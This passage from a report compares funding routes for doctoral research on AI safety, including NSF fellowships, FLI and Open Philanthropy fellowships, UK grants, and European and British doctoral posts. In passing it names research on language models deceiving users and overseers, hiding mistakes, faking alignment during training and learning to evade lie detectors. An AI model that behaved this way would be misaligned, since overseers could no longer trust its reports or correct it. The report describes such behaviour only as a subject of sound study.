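Some descriptions of the 2025 results exaggerate an AI student's chances. Cummings, citing Brennan and Muller-Parker's analysis, gives a success rate of 85% for applicants in AI and machine learning, compared with less than 5% in the life sciences. The two percentages almost certainly have different denominators. Scientific American's figures imply that about 88 AI and machine learning students won fellowships in 2025. If they were 85% of all applicants in those subjects, only about 104 people applied in them, out of roughly 15,000 across all fields, which is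 very hard to believe. The 85% is probably a share of only those applicants who received a fellowship or an honorable mention.

The life sciences figure, by contrast, must include all applicants. With 214 fellowships, a rate below 5% means that more than 4,000 people applied, but only 1,176 life scientists received a fellowship or an honorable mention. Of those 1,176, 18% received fellowships, compared with 37% across all fields, so 85% for AI would still be a strong preference. For a student deciding whether to apply, a better guide is the 20% that Cummings reports for computer science as a whole, about twice that year's overall rate. That figure must also include all applicants, because NSF promoted more than 60% of the field's honorable mentions in June alone.

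Brennan and Muller-Parker accept that AI and quantum science are national priorities, but they argue that a young applicant's merit has nothing to do with her field, so favoring certain fields means passing over some of the most talented people. They also worry about the effect on women's participation in science. NSF says in its *Additional FAQ* that it makes awards in all eligible areas while emphasizing "national workforce demand in critical STEM fields", in line with the law that governs it. It describes changes to the list of eligible fields as routine updates that reflect new science and agency priorities. Training more people in fields that need them is a reasonable goal for a government, but with a fixed number of fellowships, NSF can't fully pursue that goal and also support the best students whatever they study.

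The tilt weakened in 2026. Scientific American reports that fellowships in AI and machine learning rose by 17% to 103, and those in quantum science by 39% to 53. But the total rose by 73%, so the share for AI and machine learning fell from about 6% to 4%. Biology recovered from 14% to 19% of all fellowships, still a little below its usual range of 21% to 27%. NSF says it will again emphasize the administration's priorities in 2027. With fewer fellowships to award, it may have to choose more sharply between fields.

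### What the preference does for a safety proposal

A preference for AI probably helps a student who proposes a safety problem, since she will usually count as an AI applicant. For 2027, NSF lists AI as a subfield in all ten of its major fields, from chemistry to the social sciences, but it has no subfield for AI safety. A computing student who wants to study deception by language models could choose artificial intelligence, machine learning or natural language processing. One who wants to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits could choose formal methods.

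The choice of subfield matters because NSF uses it to find reviewers with the right expertise. They judge each proposal on its potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. NSF's examples of social benefits include people's well-being and national security, and a safety proposal can easily address both. Some reviewers may still find the risks speculative, so describing a specific experiment would help, such as testing whether a model gives users false reasons for its answers. In 2026 NSF gave applicants ratings but no written comments, so a first-year student who was turned down would not have learned whether her topic had counted against her. She also could not have applied again.

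Applicants may propose safety research that informs science and technology policy, but NSF excludes any work expressly intended to bring about a particular policy. A student could therefore propose measuring how often AI agents ignore their instructions, but not a project whose stated purpose was to persuade Congress to license such agents.

The preference doesn't favor safety over other AI research, so a proposal to make image classifiers faster benefits just as much. It could still help safety indirectly, by giving more machine learning students the freedom to change topic later. But at about 100 new fellows a year in AI and machine learning, five years of awards would cover only some 500 students, or about 2% of the country's computing doctoral students.

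The preference may also work against students who approach safety from other fields, such as a psychologist who wants to study why people trust chatbots that give bad advice. Psychology received only seven of the 500 fellowships that NSF added in June 2025. NSF has since removed its social and behavioral science directorate from the program, although psychology and the social sciences remain eligible. Brennan and Muller-Parker argue that AI research needs people from the human sciences if its effects are to be fair and ethical. The psychologist could list AI as her subfield, but her chances might then depend on whether NSF saw her as an AI researcher or as a psychologist.

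## Fellowships from AI safety funders

NSF's fellowship leaves students free to work on AI safety, but they have to apply before their second year. Two nonprofits have offered fellowships for machine learning students who care about the risks of AI, and both accepted people already partway through a doctorate. Neither is taking applications at the end of 2026, but they are worth comparing because they treat a student's topic very differently.

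The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on risks from powerful technologies, pays its fellows to study "AI existential safety". The term roughly means preventing AI from causing human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, selected promising students interested in AI's long-term effects and largely let them choose their own topics.

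### Terms and class sizes

The Future of Life Institute started the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in 2021. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years and can be extended. Fellows in the United States, Britain and Canada receive a stipend of $40,000 a year. The fellowship also includes a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the $40,000 as a maximum, so a student whose program normally pays less may get less.

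The fellowship is open to new students and to existing ones who would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research. *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021) shows that FLI wanted both groups from the start. The second group includes, for example, a second-year student who is paid to make image classifiers faster but would rather study deception by language models.

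The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 15 fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Six are listed at Berkeley. The last deadline was in November 2025. FLI has since paused all its fellowships while it reconsiders them, and its *Fellowships* page gives no date for reopening.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid similar amounts. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the doctorate. Students in any country could apply. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, added that fellows might be able to renew beyond five years and that students with other funding were welcome.

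| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1,840,000 |

Open Philanthropy accepted almost 4% of applicants for the first class of its fellowship (Open Philanthropy, 2018) and 1% for a later class (Open Philanthropy, 2021). Both rates are far below the NSF fellowship's. The class of 2022 seems to have been the last.

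The cost per fellow also varied, from about $291,000 for the 2019 class (Open Philanthropy, 2019) to $230,000 for the 2020 class and $167,000 for the 2022 class. The 2022 figure is low partly because five of the eleven fellows also held FLI fellowships, and FLI paid half their cost. At least one other fellow was already in his fifth year.

### How far Open Philanthropy restricted topics

The research had to be about AI, but there was no other formal limit on topic. Open Philanthropy published a list of suggestions centered on alignment, in three main categories: teaching AI systems what people want, making them reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and understanding their internal workings. It described these as examples, encouraged applications on other topics, and expected fellows to find promising work very different from the papers it cited. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide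 which research was most valuable.

Open Philanthropy applied the restriction when it selected fellows, and relied on their judgment afterwards. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, as well as an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. A student interested only in faster image classifiers could have applied, but would probably have lost to someone who cared about those effects.

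The class of 2022 shows how much variety this allowed. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), the five fellows whose costs FLI shared all describe their work in terms of safety or aligning AI with human values. The other six vary more. Lauro Langosco's main interest was alignment. Maksym Andriushchenko worked on robustness and had helped build a standard test for it. Daniel Kunin was using ideas from physics to explain how neural networks learn, and his description doesn't mention safety. Eleven short biographies are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the two funders' stated rules.

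### Four projects under FLI's definition

FLI counts two kinds of work as existential safety research. The first is research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which kinds of work could reduce the risk. The second is technical research that could help reduce the risk "to extremely low levels". FLI's examples include inspecting and verifying AI systems, protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, and designing objectives that give a system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources.

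Preventing lesser disasters and making AI more competent in general also don't automatically qualify, according to FLI. Either can still qualify as part of a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk. The examples below show how FLI would probably judge four projects.

**Measuring whether language models deceive their users** probably qualifies. FLI wants ways to measure properties that make a catastrophe more likely, and it gives deceiving human overseers as an example of risky behavior. The student would do best to study deception that could matter in a much more powerful system, such as hiding mistakes from the people checking its work, rather than exaggerating the quality of a product.

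A project to help a self-driving car cope with glare doesn't qualify for an FLI fellowship on its own, because FLI specifically mentions avoiding car crashes as a lesser problem. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program would have suited it well. To satisfy FLI, the student would need to be developing a general way for AI systems to recognize unfamiliar situations, using the car as a test case, and to explain credibly how the method could work for more dangerous systems.

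**Removing racial bias from software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.** FLI excludes this by name too, though it calls such work valuable. The project is also harder to adapt. A study of how models acquire goals their designers didn't intend might qualify, but that would be a different question. Open Philanthropy's rules would have allowed the original project, although its interest in long-term effects would probably have counted against it.

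**Testing whether the shortcuts that speed up an image classifier make it easier to fool.** The student would need a good argument to show that her findings also apply to the safeguards on advanced AI. The project's closeness to ordinary work on faster classifiers is an advantage on an NSF grant but a weakness with AI safety funders, because most failures of a phone's camera software don't threaten anyone's survival.

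FLI could therefore give different answers to two students running the same experiments, depending on how they plan to use the results. This makes the definition more flexible than it first appears, but it also favors applicants who are good at linking their work to extinction.

### The conditions on a fellow's pay

Like an NSF fellow, a Buterin fellow doesn't depend on her advisor's grant for her stipend. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes terms that made the funding conditional on working on existential safety, as FLI defines it. Fellows had to show each year that they were still eligible in a progress report of about one page.

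A fellow who decides in her third year that bias in the courts matters more than extinction could lose two years of pay, much as a research assistant could by leaving her advisor's project. But FLI's definition covers a whole field, so a fellow can change research questions several times and still qualify. A student who is sure she wants to work on existential safety may never notice the restriction.

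She also needs an advisor who will confirm to FLI that he supports her safety research. This protects her from winning a fellowship and then finding that her advisor expects her to work on something else. But if the student whose advisor knows only computer vision can't get his agreement, she has to find someone who will agree before FLI will pay her.

FLI believes that working at a company that is racing to build human-level AI without pushing for strong and binding regulation is bad for humanity, even on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who joins such a company within two years of the fellowship ending must donate half of her gross pay, including stock, to a charity that she and FLI agree on.

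FLI says it wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable aim, since a student who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to publish evidence that its models are dangerous. But these companies employ many safety researchers, so the condition could deter a student who would otherwise do the research FLI wants. The condition does not restrict dissertation topics, though a student who rules out these companies as employers may have less reason to choose topics that interest them.

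### What past fellows went on to study

The fellows whose later work is easiest to trace have mostly stayed in AI safety. FLI lists two 2023 papers by Stephen Casper, a fellow at MIT, on finding inputs that make language models misbehave. Casper also worked with two other fellows from the class of 2022, Cynthia Chen in Zurich and Usman Anwar in Cambridge, on a paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback. Both funders hoped to build a community. A joint paper by fellows at three universities suggests they had some success, although the fellows may have met in other ways.

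Zhijing Jin, who held both fellowships, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. FLI credits her group with 11 safety papers, on subjects such as removing harmful behavior from language models and whether AI agents can share a limited resource without exhausting it. One of the papers, on political bias in language models, doesn't obviously meet FLI's definition. FLI may interpret it generously, though it may not have funded every paper on the list.

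Adam Gleave, another member of Open Philanthropy's class of 2022, earned his doctorate at Berkeley and now runs FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit. FAR.AI's page on him lists a 2025 paper on whether training a language model against a lie detector makes it honest or just better at evading detection. The researchers found that such training can reduce deception under some conditions, such as when the detector catches most lies.

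The fellowships don't explain all these choices. Gleave, the fellow already in his fifth year, had by then shown that an AI player can beat a strong opponent by behaving in ways that look random, so the money came too late to have led him to that topic. The other fellows had also told the funders they wanted to do this kind of work. A better test would be to count how many of the 393 people Open Philanthropy turned down in 2021 worked on safety anyway, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

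### Whether guaranteed money makes a student independent

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews that MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, conducted in 2024 with senior researchers, funders and others in the field. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they would rather support a few established research directions than many speculative ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favors theoretical work on alignment, objected that the established directions were unlikely to solve the hardest problems. He wanted funders to give talented newcomers several years to think, with no required plan and little evaluation.

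Ryan Kidd replied that this sounded a lot like funding more exploratory doctorates in AI safety. He offered to consider applications, which he also invites on his profile on Manifund, a website through which selected people give out donors' money. He pointed to an essay by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that doctoral students have unusual autonomy. They are "basically guaranteed" funding for three to five years, and with a hands-off advisor they can work on almost any topic. Kidd thought that fellowships such as FLI's made this freedom more secure.

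Benson-Tilsen answered that it would work only for students who didn't care what the people around them thought, including their funders and advisors. Doctoral students have to impress professors and conference reviewers, who he believed could not judge work on the core problems of alignment. He suggested that funders explicitly tell students that the money was not meant for winning academic approval.

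In arguing that students have autonomy, Gleave and colleagues overstate how secure most students' funding is, because a research assistant's pay usually depends on a particular grant. Gleave's own circumstances were also unusually good. According to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, his advisor was Stuart Russell, a leading figure in AI safety, and he belonged to a Berkeley center devoted to the subject. A five-year fellowship makes the claim of secure funding roughly true, provided the student remains eligible.

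A hands-off advisor is a bigger problem. Gleave and colleagues recommend a doctorate mainly because an experienced mentor can tell a student every week whether her ideas are promising, while testing one herself might take six months. An advisor who leaves her alone can't do this. Some advisors give close attention without controlling the topic, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that mentorship varies a lot in quality. They also advise students to spend the first year or two learning to carry out projects, even if the projects are other people's and have nothing to do with safety. That leaves about three years of independence in a five-year doctorate.

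Benson-Tilsen is right that academic judgment influences students, and Gleave and colleagues partly agree. They write that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact, and that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work. But they see some benefit in the pressure to publish, because it teaches students to explain and defend their ideas to other machine learning researchers.

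The pressure also affects some safety problems much more than others. Fellows have published safety research at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ACL, so reviewers will evidently accept it. A student who measures deception in language models can produce the experiments reviewers expect, but one who wants to spend three years on a new theory of what makes a mind safe may have nothing to submit. The papers FLI lists are mostly experimental. This fits Benson-Tilsen's view, though experimental work may also suit more students.

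His doubts about advisors are harder to assess. He suspected that professors would promise to support a student's exploratory research just to get the funding, and guessed that only about 1.5 of the roughly dozen he knew of on FLI's list of researchers would be happy to do so. He admitted he could be wrong and asked for data. A fellow costs an advisor almost nothing, so an insincere promise is possible. But a student with her own funding may do well enough with an indifferent advisor if she mainly wants to be left alone, and will have more trouble if she needs help.

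It's also unclear whether leaving academia would solve the problem. Kidd said there were few opportunities anywhere for people doing purely theoretical safety research, and the funders MATS interviewed were part of the reason. A fellowship at least gives a theorist several years before she has to convince one of those funders.

### Paying students or paying supervisors

A safety funder can also give money to professors and let them hire students. A professor can judge applicants in person, and will already have agreed to supervise work on the funded problem. The drawback is that the student becomes a research assistant again, working on her advisor's safety project rather than her own.

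The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project mostly works this way. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money is for established researchers, such as the Canadian researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, whose AI institute announced their grants in February (Amii, 2026). Doctoral students can collaborate on an application but can't lead one unless their university employs them for the length of the grant (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). The AI Security Institute assumes that most universities don't employ their doctoral students, but many in continental Europe do, and their students could in principle lead an application.

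A grant can pay a doctoral student to work on the project, but the institute doesn't intend it to cover a full four-year doctorate. It recommends that projects last six to 24 months, or four to six months if it funds them directly. It pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on agreed milestones. The funding agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, so a student could lose her pay because her advisor changed jobs.

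The institute accepts a fairly wide range of topics, including deception, new threats as well as defenses, and image models if the applicant can show that the work matters for safety. The student who wants to know whether faster classifiers are easier to fool might have a better chance here than with FLI, but only if a professor includes her question in the proposal.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute has also run a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for researchers at universities and nonprofits, and has funded 20 projects on AI's risks to society and infrastructure. The Alignment Project is closed. In February the British government said a second round was due to open, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely and promises other academic grants.

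Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was more open to students in its 2025 call for research on technical AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million, more than four times the cost of all five classes of its fellowship. Grants could pay for a project lasting six months to two years or help a new professor start a laboratory. Graduate students could apply too, starting with a 300-word summary that the project's leader was supposed to submit. The example given was a student who needed more computing power, so the call may have suited students who already had a stipend better than those who needed one.

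This call was also more specific about topics than the fellowship. It listed 21 research areas and marked its favorites, which included experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. It was a good fit for a student interested in deception. But the call set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to controlling superhuman AI, which supports Benson-Tilsen's complaint about funders. Open Philanthropy said its choices partly reflected what its staff knew how to evaluate.

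The best argument for paying students directly is that an interested student can draw a professor into a new subject. A professor may be unwilling to spend a grant on AI safety but happy to supervise a student who has her own stipend. If the work goes well, the professor may apply for safety grants and hire more students. One advisor in the survey by Graddy-Reed and colleagues saw an NSF fellowship in a similar way.

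Jin's career may show the same effect. Rada Mihalcea and Mrinmaya Sachan, two of the four professors who supervised her doctorate, appear to have co-authored papers on FLI's list of her group's safety research. They may have been interested in safety before they met her, so this doesn't show who influenced whom. But Jin now supervises students herself, so funding one student has helped produce a new supervisor.

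Paying students works less well when nobody can or will supervise them. In that case, a grant that helps a new professor set up a laboratory may do more good. A student who has a willing advisor and lacks only a stipend currently has few options. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving referred individuals at any career stage to a separate program for people moving into the field. Other fellowships are narrower, such as the one in Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)*, which is for doctoral students in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people.

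## Salaried project posts and personal awards in Europe

A fellowship from a safety funder pays a student to work on her own question. Many doctoral candidates in continental Europe instead hold project posts, which are salaried university jobs lasting three or four years, with a topic set before anyone is hired.

American research assistants also work on projects that their advisors raised money for, but many of them choose a project after they arrive. In Europe, the job advertisement often states the topic, so an applicant who already wants to work on AI safety can look for a post on it. A student who discovers AI safety a year into a post on something else has less time to change topics than an American student would, and may have to find another job.

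### From grant to contract

A project post usually begins with a professor's grant application. If the application succeeds, the university advertises the job, lists the degrees it will accept and interviews the best applicants.

The main alternative to a salaried project post is a personal award, which a candidate wins herself. *Should I pursue a PhD in radiology?*, a guide for doctors, describes the research that follows as "much freer". But these awards are highly competitive and usually go to people further along in their careers, so someone who has just finished a master's degree is more likely to get a project post.

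In October 2024, Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands advertised a post on aligning large language models with human values, titled *Key Enabling Methodologies (KEMs) for Harmonising LLMs with Societal Values*. It offered four years of full-time employment at €2,872 to €3,670 a month, under the collective labor agreement for Dutch universities. With 8% holiday pay and an 8.3% year-end bonus, that came to about €40,000 to €51,000 a year before tax. The job also included a pension and paid maternity leave, and the candidate would spend 10% of their time teaching.

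After nine months, the university holds a "go/no-go" evaluation to decide whether the candidate continues. Someone who has spent those months reading about a different subject may have little work to present. But a candidate who leaves at this point would lose less than a year.

A post advertised as alignment work may not be a machine learning job. The Eindhoven post was in the industrial design department, which asked for a degree in industrial design, human-computer interaction or a related field. The candidate would develop design methods that people in many professions could use to align language models with their values. A machine learning graduate who wanted to test whether models deceive their users would probably not have qualified, and would have had little chance to run such tests in the job.

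German universities usually pay doctoral researchers at grade E13 of the public-sector pay agreement for the federal states. Many contracts are part-time, though computing departments tend to offer more hours than humanities departments. Germany's law on fixed-term academic employment, the *Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz*, has long let universities employ someone for up to six years in total before the doctorate. A contract that depends on a grant can end when the grant does, so a candidate may need more than one contract to finish. She can propose a new topic at each renewal, but her professor can refuse it.

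The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich announced two posts in the same field as Eindhoven's. One candidate would study how language models affect vulnerable groups and develop ethical principles for aligning the models. The other would work on ethical and legal standards for mental health tools that use language models. The institute had chosen both topics and named the supervising professor before anyone applied.

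German professors can also hire doctoral researchers with money from the university's regular budget. These jobs usually involve more teaching, but no outside sponsor expects results on a stated project, so the candidate and the professor can agree on a topic.

### When the candidate chooses

*A comparison of best practices for doctoral training*, which covers biomedical programs in Europe and North America, finds that the American timetable has a clear advantage. American students have about two years before their qualifying examination to visit laboratories, discuss possible projects and write a research plan. European candidates are also supposed to prepare their own projects, but they may have to start before they have had a chance to. Their supervisors probably have strong views on what they should work on, especially if a project grant funds the position.

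The contrast is likely to be weaker in machine learning, where many American professors choose applicants for their own groups and put them to work in the first year. Still, an American student can often switch groups in her second year without giving up her place in the program, whereas a European candidate with a project post has a contract to do a particular job.

European doctoral candidates normally have a master's degree before they start, and many of them explore research topics while earning it. A student who writes her master's thesis on deception by language models can find out whether she likes the subject, then apply only for doctoral posts that fit. But a student who writes hers on image classifiers may commit to another four years of working on them before she gives AI safety much thought.

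### EU doctoral networks

The Eindhoven and Munich posts both belong to alignAI, one of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral networks that the European Union funds. In each network, organizations in at least three countries hire doctoral candidates to work on linked projects. Arfi's *MSCA Doctoral Networks* sets out the rules for the 2026 call on behalf of the EU agency that runs the program. The organizations applying for funding propose a research project made up of individual doctoral projects, so they largely choose the topics before they hire anyone.

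The EU funds each candidate for up to 36 months, or 48 if several universities award the degree together. A network can have at most 540 months of paid employment in total, enough for 15 candidates on 36-month contracts. Eindhoven was offering four years, so it presumably planned to pay for the fourth from other money.

For networks in the 2026 call, the employer receives €4,250 a month toward each candidate's salary, adjusted for the local cost of living, and another €710 toward the costs of moving abroad. It also gets €1,600 a month per candidate for research, training and networking, or €57,600 over three years. Some of that could pay for computing, which the NSF fellowship doesn't cover.

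ERA Portal Austria's *MSCA programme opens €593 million call in doctoral programmes and research* (2026) reports that the 2026 call, worth €593 million, should support more than 130 programs and over 2,000 doctoral researchers. The EU usually lets researchers choose their own topics, according to Science|Business' *MSCA’s €30 million call is the latest step in the EU’s ambition*. A group of professors can therefore propose a network on AI safety, but only 9% of applications for standard networks succeeded in the 2025 call.

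This year the EU has added €30 million for networks on AI in science. Arfi describes the aim as training researchers in AI-driven methods across all disciplines. A safety proposal could fit if it dealt with, for example, how to catch mistakes made by an AI system that designs experiments. A proposal on whether chatbots deceive the public would have to compete for the regular funding.

According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the alignAI network was to train 17 candidates. Nine would work on language models in education, mental health and news, with candidates from the social sciences and humanities "twinned" with technical ones. The other eight would study questions common to all three uses. Explainability and fairness were the guiding principles.

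The Future of Life Institute would probably not count most of this as safety research, because an unfair news recommender does not threaten human survival. But a technical candidate in the mental health group might well be able to study whether a chatbot gives patients false reassurance, or whether its explanations match how it reached its advice, provided the work fits the project they were hired for. That is close to what the student interested in deception wants to do.

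These projects also take a long time to reach a candidate. The network answered a 2023 call, when its founders wrote that use of language models had risen "in recent months" because of ChatGPT. It started in September 2024, and applications for the Eindhoven job closed that December. A candidate who started in early 2025 would finish in early 2029, working on a topic that professors had outlined more than five years earlier. Language models have changed a lot since 2023, so a safety problem that looked important then may be solved or obsolete by the time the candidate defends the dissertation.

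Under the 2026 rules, candidates in a standard network can spend up to half their time at other organizations. This may be their best opportunity to change direction without leaving. If a partner has a group working on robustness or deception, a candidate could arrange a long visit there and bring the group's questions back into her own project. Her supervisor would have to agree, and the visit would have to serve the project the network was funded to carry out.

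The networks also have a mobility rule, which excludes anyone who has lived or worked in the hiring country for more than 12 of the previous 36 months. Someone who had just finished a two-year master's degree in Eindhoven could not have taken the Eindhoven post. A second-year doctoral candidate in the Netherlands who wanted to leave her classifier project for alignAI could not have taken it either, although she could have applied for a post in Munich.

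Another network, CAVECORE, advertised 15 posts on testing and validating robots that use AI. Its candidates will develop ways to evaluate the robots' safety and reliability in open-ended environments. The posts would suit someone who wanted to work on making robots detect unfamiliar conditions and slow down. The advertisement listed the doctoral topics, so applicants would know from the start that they would work on robots and not chatbots.

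### British centres for doctoral training

Doctoral students in Britain are usually not employees. Funded students receive a stipend and have their fees paid. Millington writes in *Funding and Financial Stability During Your PhD* that universities advertise some funded places with a predefined project and others with only a theme, within which students propose their own research. Funded doctorates offer financial stability, but Millington warns that they can be narrow and leave little room to change research themes.

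Centres for doctoral training fall somewhere between a project post and a fellowship. Each admits groups of students to work on a broad theme. One at the University of York, SAINTS, calls itself Britain's first multidisciplinary doctoral program devoted solely to AI safety. *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes the centre's subject as the safety of increasingly autonomous systems over their lifetimes, as the systems and their surroundings change. The centre draws on law, philosophy, sociology and the health sciences as well as computing.

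Applicants to SAINTS don't need a project or a supervisor. According to SAINTS CDT's *Frequently asked questions*, the centre defines research projects after making offers. Taught courses and group work then take up much of the first six months. An applicant can therefore commit to AI safety without knowing whether she would rather study self-driving cars or language models. But she takes a risk by accepting a place before she knows exactly what she will work on and, perhaps, with whom.

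The *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)* invited applications for funded four-year places starting in September 2026. A student who spends most of the first six months on courses still has three and a half years for research, longer than a whole contract in a standard EU network.

Centres can restrict places more than their names suggest. In May 2025 York advertised a SAINTS place for British students with a background in law, which excluded machine learning graduates without one. University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists a stipend of £20,780, which is lower than Eindhoven's pay even though British stipends are tax-free.

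King's College London and Imperial College London also have a centre for safe AI, but the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *PhD programme* requires its students to use symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and models that a computer can reason about. Such models can be checked, and sometimes proved safe. A student there could specify what an AI agent must never do and build a system to verify that it complies. A student who wanted to study how a neural network represents a lie would have to connect that work to symbolic methods or do it elsewhere.

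### What Belgian candidates can decide

For *Both a Blessing and a Curse* (2025), Glorieux, Spruyt and van Tienoven asked 42 doctoral candidates in Belgium about their autonomy, in nine focus groups and three individual interviews. The candidates included teaching assistants, holders of personal awards and people on project funding. Their fields ranged from medicine and engineering to the human sciences.

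The candidates had hoped to control their own time, develop themselves and feel that the project was theirs. They mostly described "operational" autonomy, meaning control over how they organized and carried out the research. They had less "strategic" autonomy, meaning control over the research agenda and content. For example, a candidate who makes image classifiers faster may be free to choose her experiments, software and working hours but have no say in whether she works on image classifiers. Researchers who only ask doctoral candidates whether they feel free can easily miss this difference.

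Many of them also experienced their freedom as chaos. They complained of unclear expectations, too little contact and poor support from supervisors. Glorieux and colleagues call this "negative freedom", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's term for freedom from interference. It is of limited use to someone who lacks the knowledge or help to do what she wants. A student who moves into AI safety under a supervisor who has never worked on it could easily end up in this position. Glorieux and colleagues recommend, among other things, regular feedback, second supervisors and a better match between a supervisor's expertise and the candidate's topic.

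The interviews revealed systematic differences both between and within disciplines. But the 42 people interviewed were spread across three types of appointment and several fields, so only a few can have shared the same combination, and the interviews can't establish how much freer one group was than another.

In another study, Glorieux examined whether doctoral candidates at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel see themselves as students or employees. Times Higher Education's *PhD candidates divided on whether they're students or employees* reports that almost 30% of teaching assistants considered themselves fully employees and another 35% mainly so. More than a fifth of candidates in the human sciences felt fully like employees, compared with about 17% in the life sciences and medicine and less than 10% in the natural sciences and bioscience engineering.

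Humanities candidates also tend to have a lot of independence and ownership over their projects. In the sciences, where candidates more often join a laboratory's existing research, few feel fully like employees. So feeling like an employee doesn't seem to go with having less control, though the way project posts work might suggest that it would.

Personal freedom may not help much if other conditions are bad. *Pitfalls and Progress* (Glorieux, 2025), a dissertation based on data from 2017 to 2024, found that teaching assistants at the same university were less confident of finishing their doctorates. The difference was linked to how the doctorate was going, not to the characteristics they had started with. Early experiences of supervisor support, passion for research and time pressure significantly predicted dropping out.

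An imposed topic can contribute to this too. For *Et si j'avais choisi mon sujet de thèse?*, Frenay, Boudrenghien and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 former doctoral students, 13 of whom had not finished. They identified seven paths through the doctorate, which they explained partly by whether the student had chosen the topic, negotiated it or had it imposed on her. Her motives for starting, her supervisor's support and whether she came to feel the topic was her own were also part of the explanation. Students can evidently come to feel that a topic someone else chose is their own, so an assigned safety problem need not be a bad start.

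### The Dutch scholarship experiment

From 2016 to 2024, the Dutch government ran an experiment called *promotieonderwijs*, which let universities admit doctoral candidates as students on scholarships instead of hiring them as employees. The candidates gave up a salary and employment rights, and in return they were supposed to get more say over their research proposals. The government also hoped to produce more doctorates and prepare candidates better for the job market.

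Most universities weren't interested in the experiment. Cursor's *Minister’s decision on PhD students raises eyebrows* reports that only 865 of the 2,000 places were filled, and that Eindhoven saw no merit in a scholarship system. The University of Groningen took 850 places in the first round and Erasmus University Rotterdam took 15. The education minister closed the experiment to new applications in 2018, but parliament pressed for another round and Groningen added 650 places, bringing its total to 1,500.

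Lommertzen, de Visser and colleagues (2022) evaluated the experiment for the education ministry in *Eindevaluatie experiment promotieonderwijs*. They compared about 150 scholarship students with about 445 employees, using a June 2021 survey of Groningen's doctoral candidates. The table shows the results most relevant to choice of topic.

| Groningen candidates, 2021 | Employees | Scholarship students |
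|---|---|---|
| Designed all or most of the research proposal | 16% | 40% |
| Designed it together with supervisors | 24% | 35% |
| Had a minor role in the proposal or none | 60% | 24% |
| Agree they are free to choose direction and methods | 79% | 77% |
| Agree there is room for their own ideas | 82% | 84% |
| Would like more autonomy in their research | 26% | 16% |
| Are the only person working on their topic | 30% | 53% |
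| Think they could not change supervisor | 26% | 19% |

Scholarship students had far more influence on the proposal, but once the research was under way the two groups reported nearly the same freedom. Employees were somewhat more likely to want additional autonomy, so they may have had slightly less freedom than their similar scores on direction and methods suggest. A scholarship would have helped a student interested in AI safety most at the beginning, when she could have proposed a project on deception by language models and had a better chance of working on it. A scholarship student who discovered the subject in her second year was probably not much freer to take it up than an employee.

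The freedom had limits even at the beginning. One interviewee told the evaluators that departments described in a page and a half the research they wanted, then invited applicants to write their "own" proposals. Applicants often knew the professor already, for example from a master's program, and the proposal had to suit the department. Under the rules, a Groningen professor who worked on computer vision could have steered an applicant toward that field.

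The figures probably overstate the scholarship's effect. Lommertzen and colleagues acknowledge that people with their own ideas may have been more likely to apply for a scholarship or to get one. A confusing survey question also led 80 scholarship students to identify themselves as employees. They never saw the questions meant for scholarship students, so the evaluators had to leave them out. And the figures cover every field at one university, while computing has more large projects than most fields.

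The Dutch organization of doctoral candidates, PNN, had already reached a more negative conclusion in *Scholarship PhD candidates do not experience more freedom in their research*. Among the 1,601 candidates surveyed, scholarship holders were no freer to conduct their research than employees, at Groningen or elsewhere. PNN campaigned against the experiment, so it had a stake in the answer, but its result is consistent with the official evaluation, which found a clear difference only in who designed the proposal.

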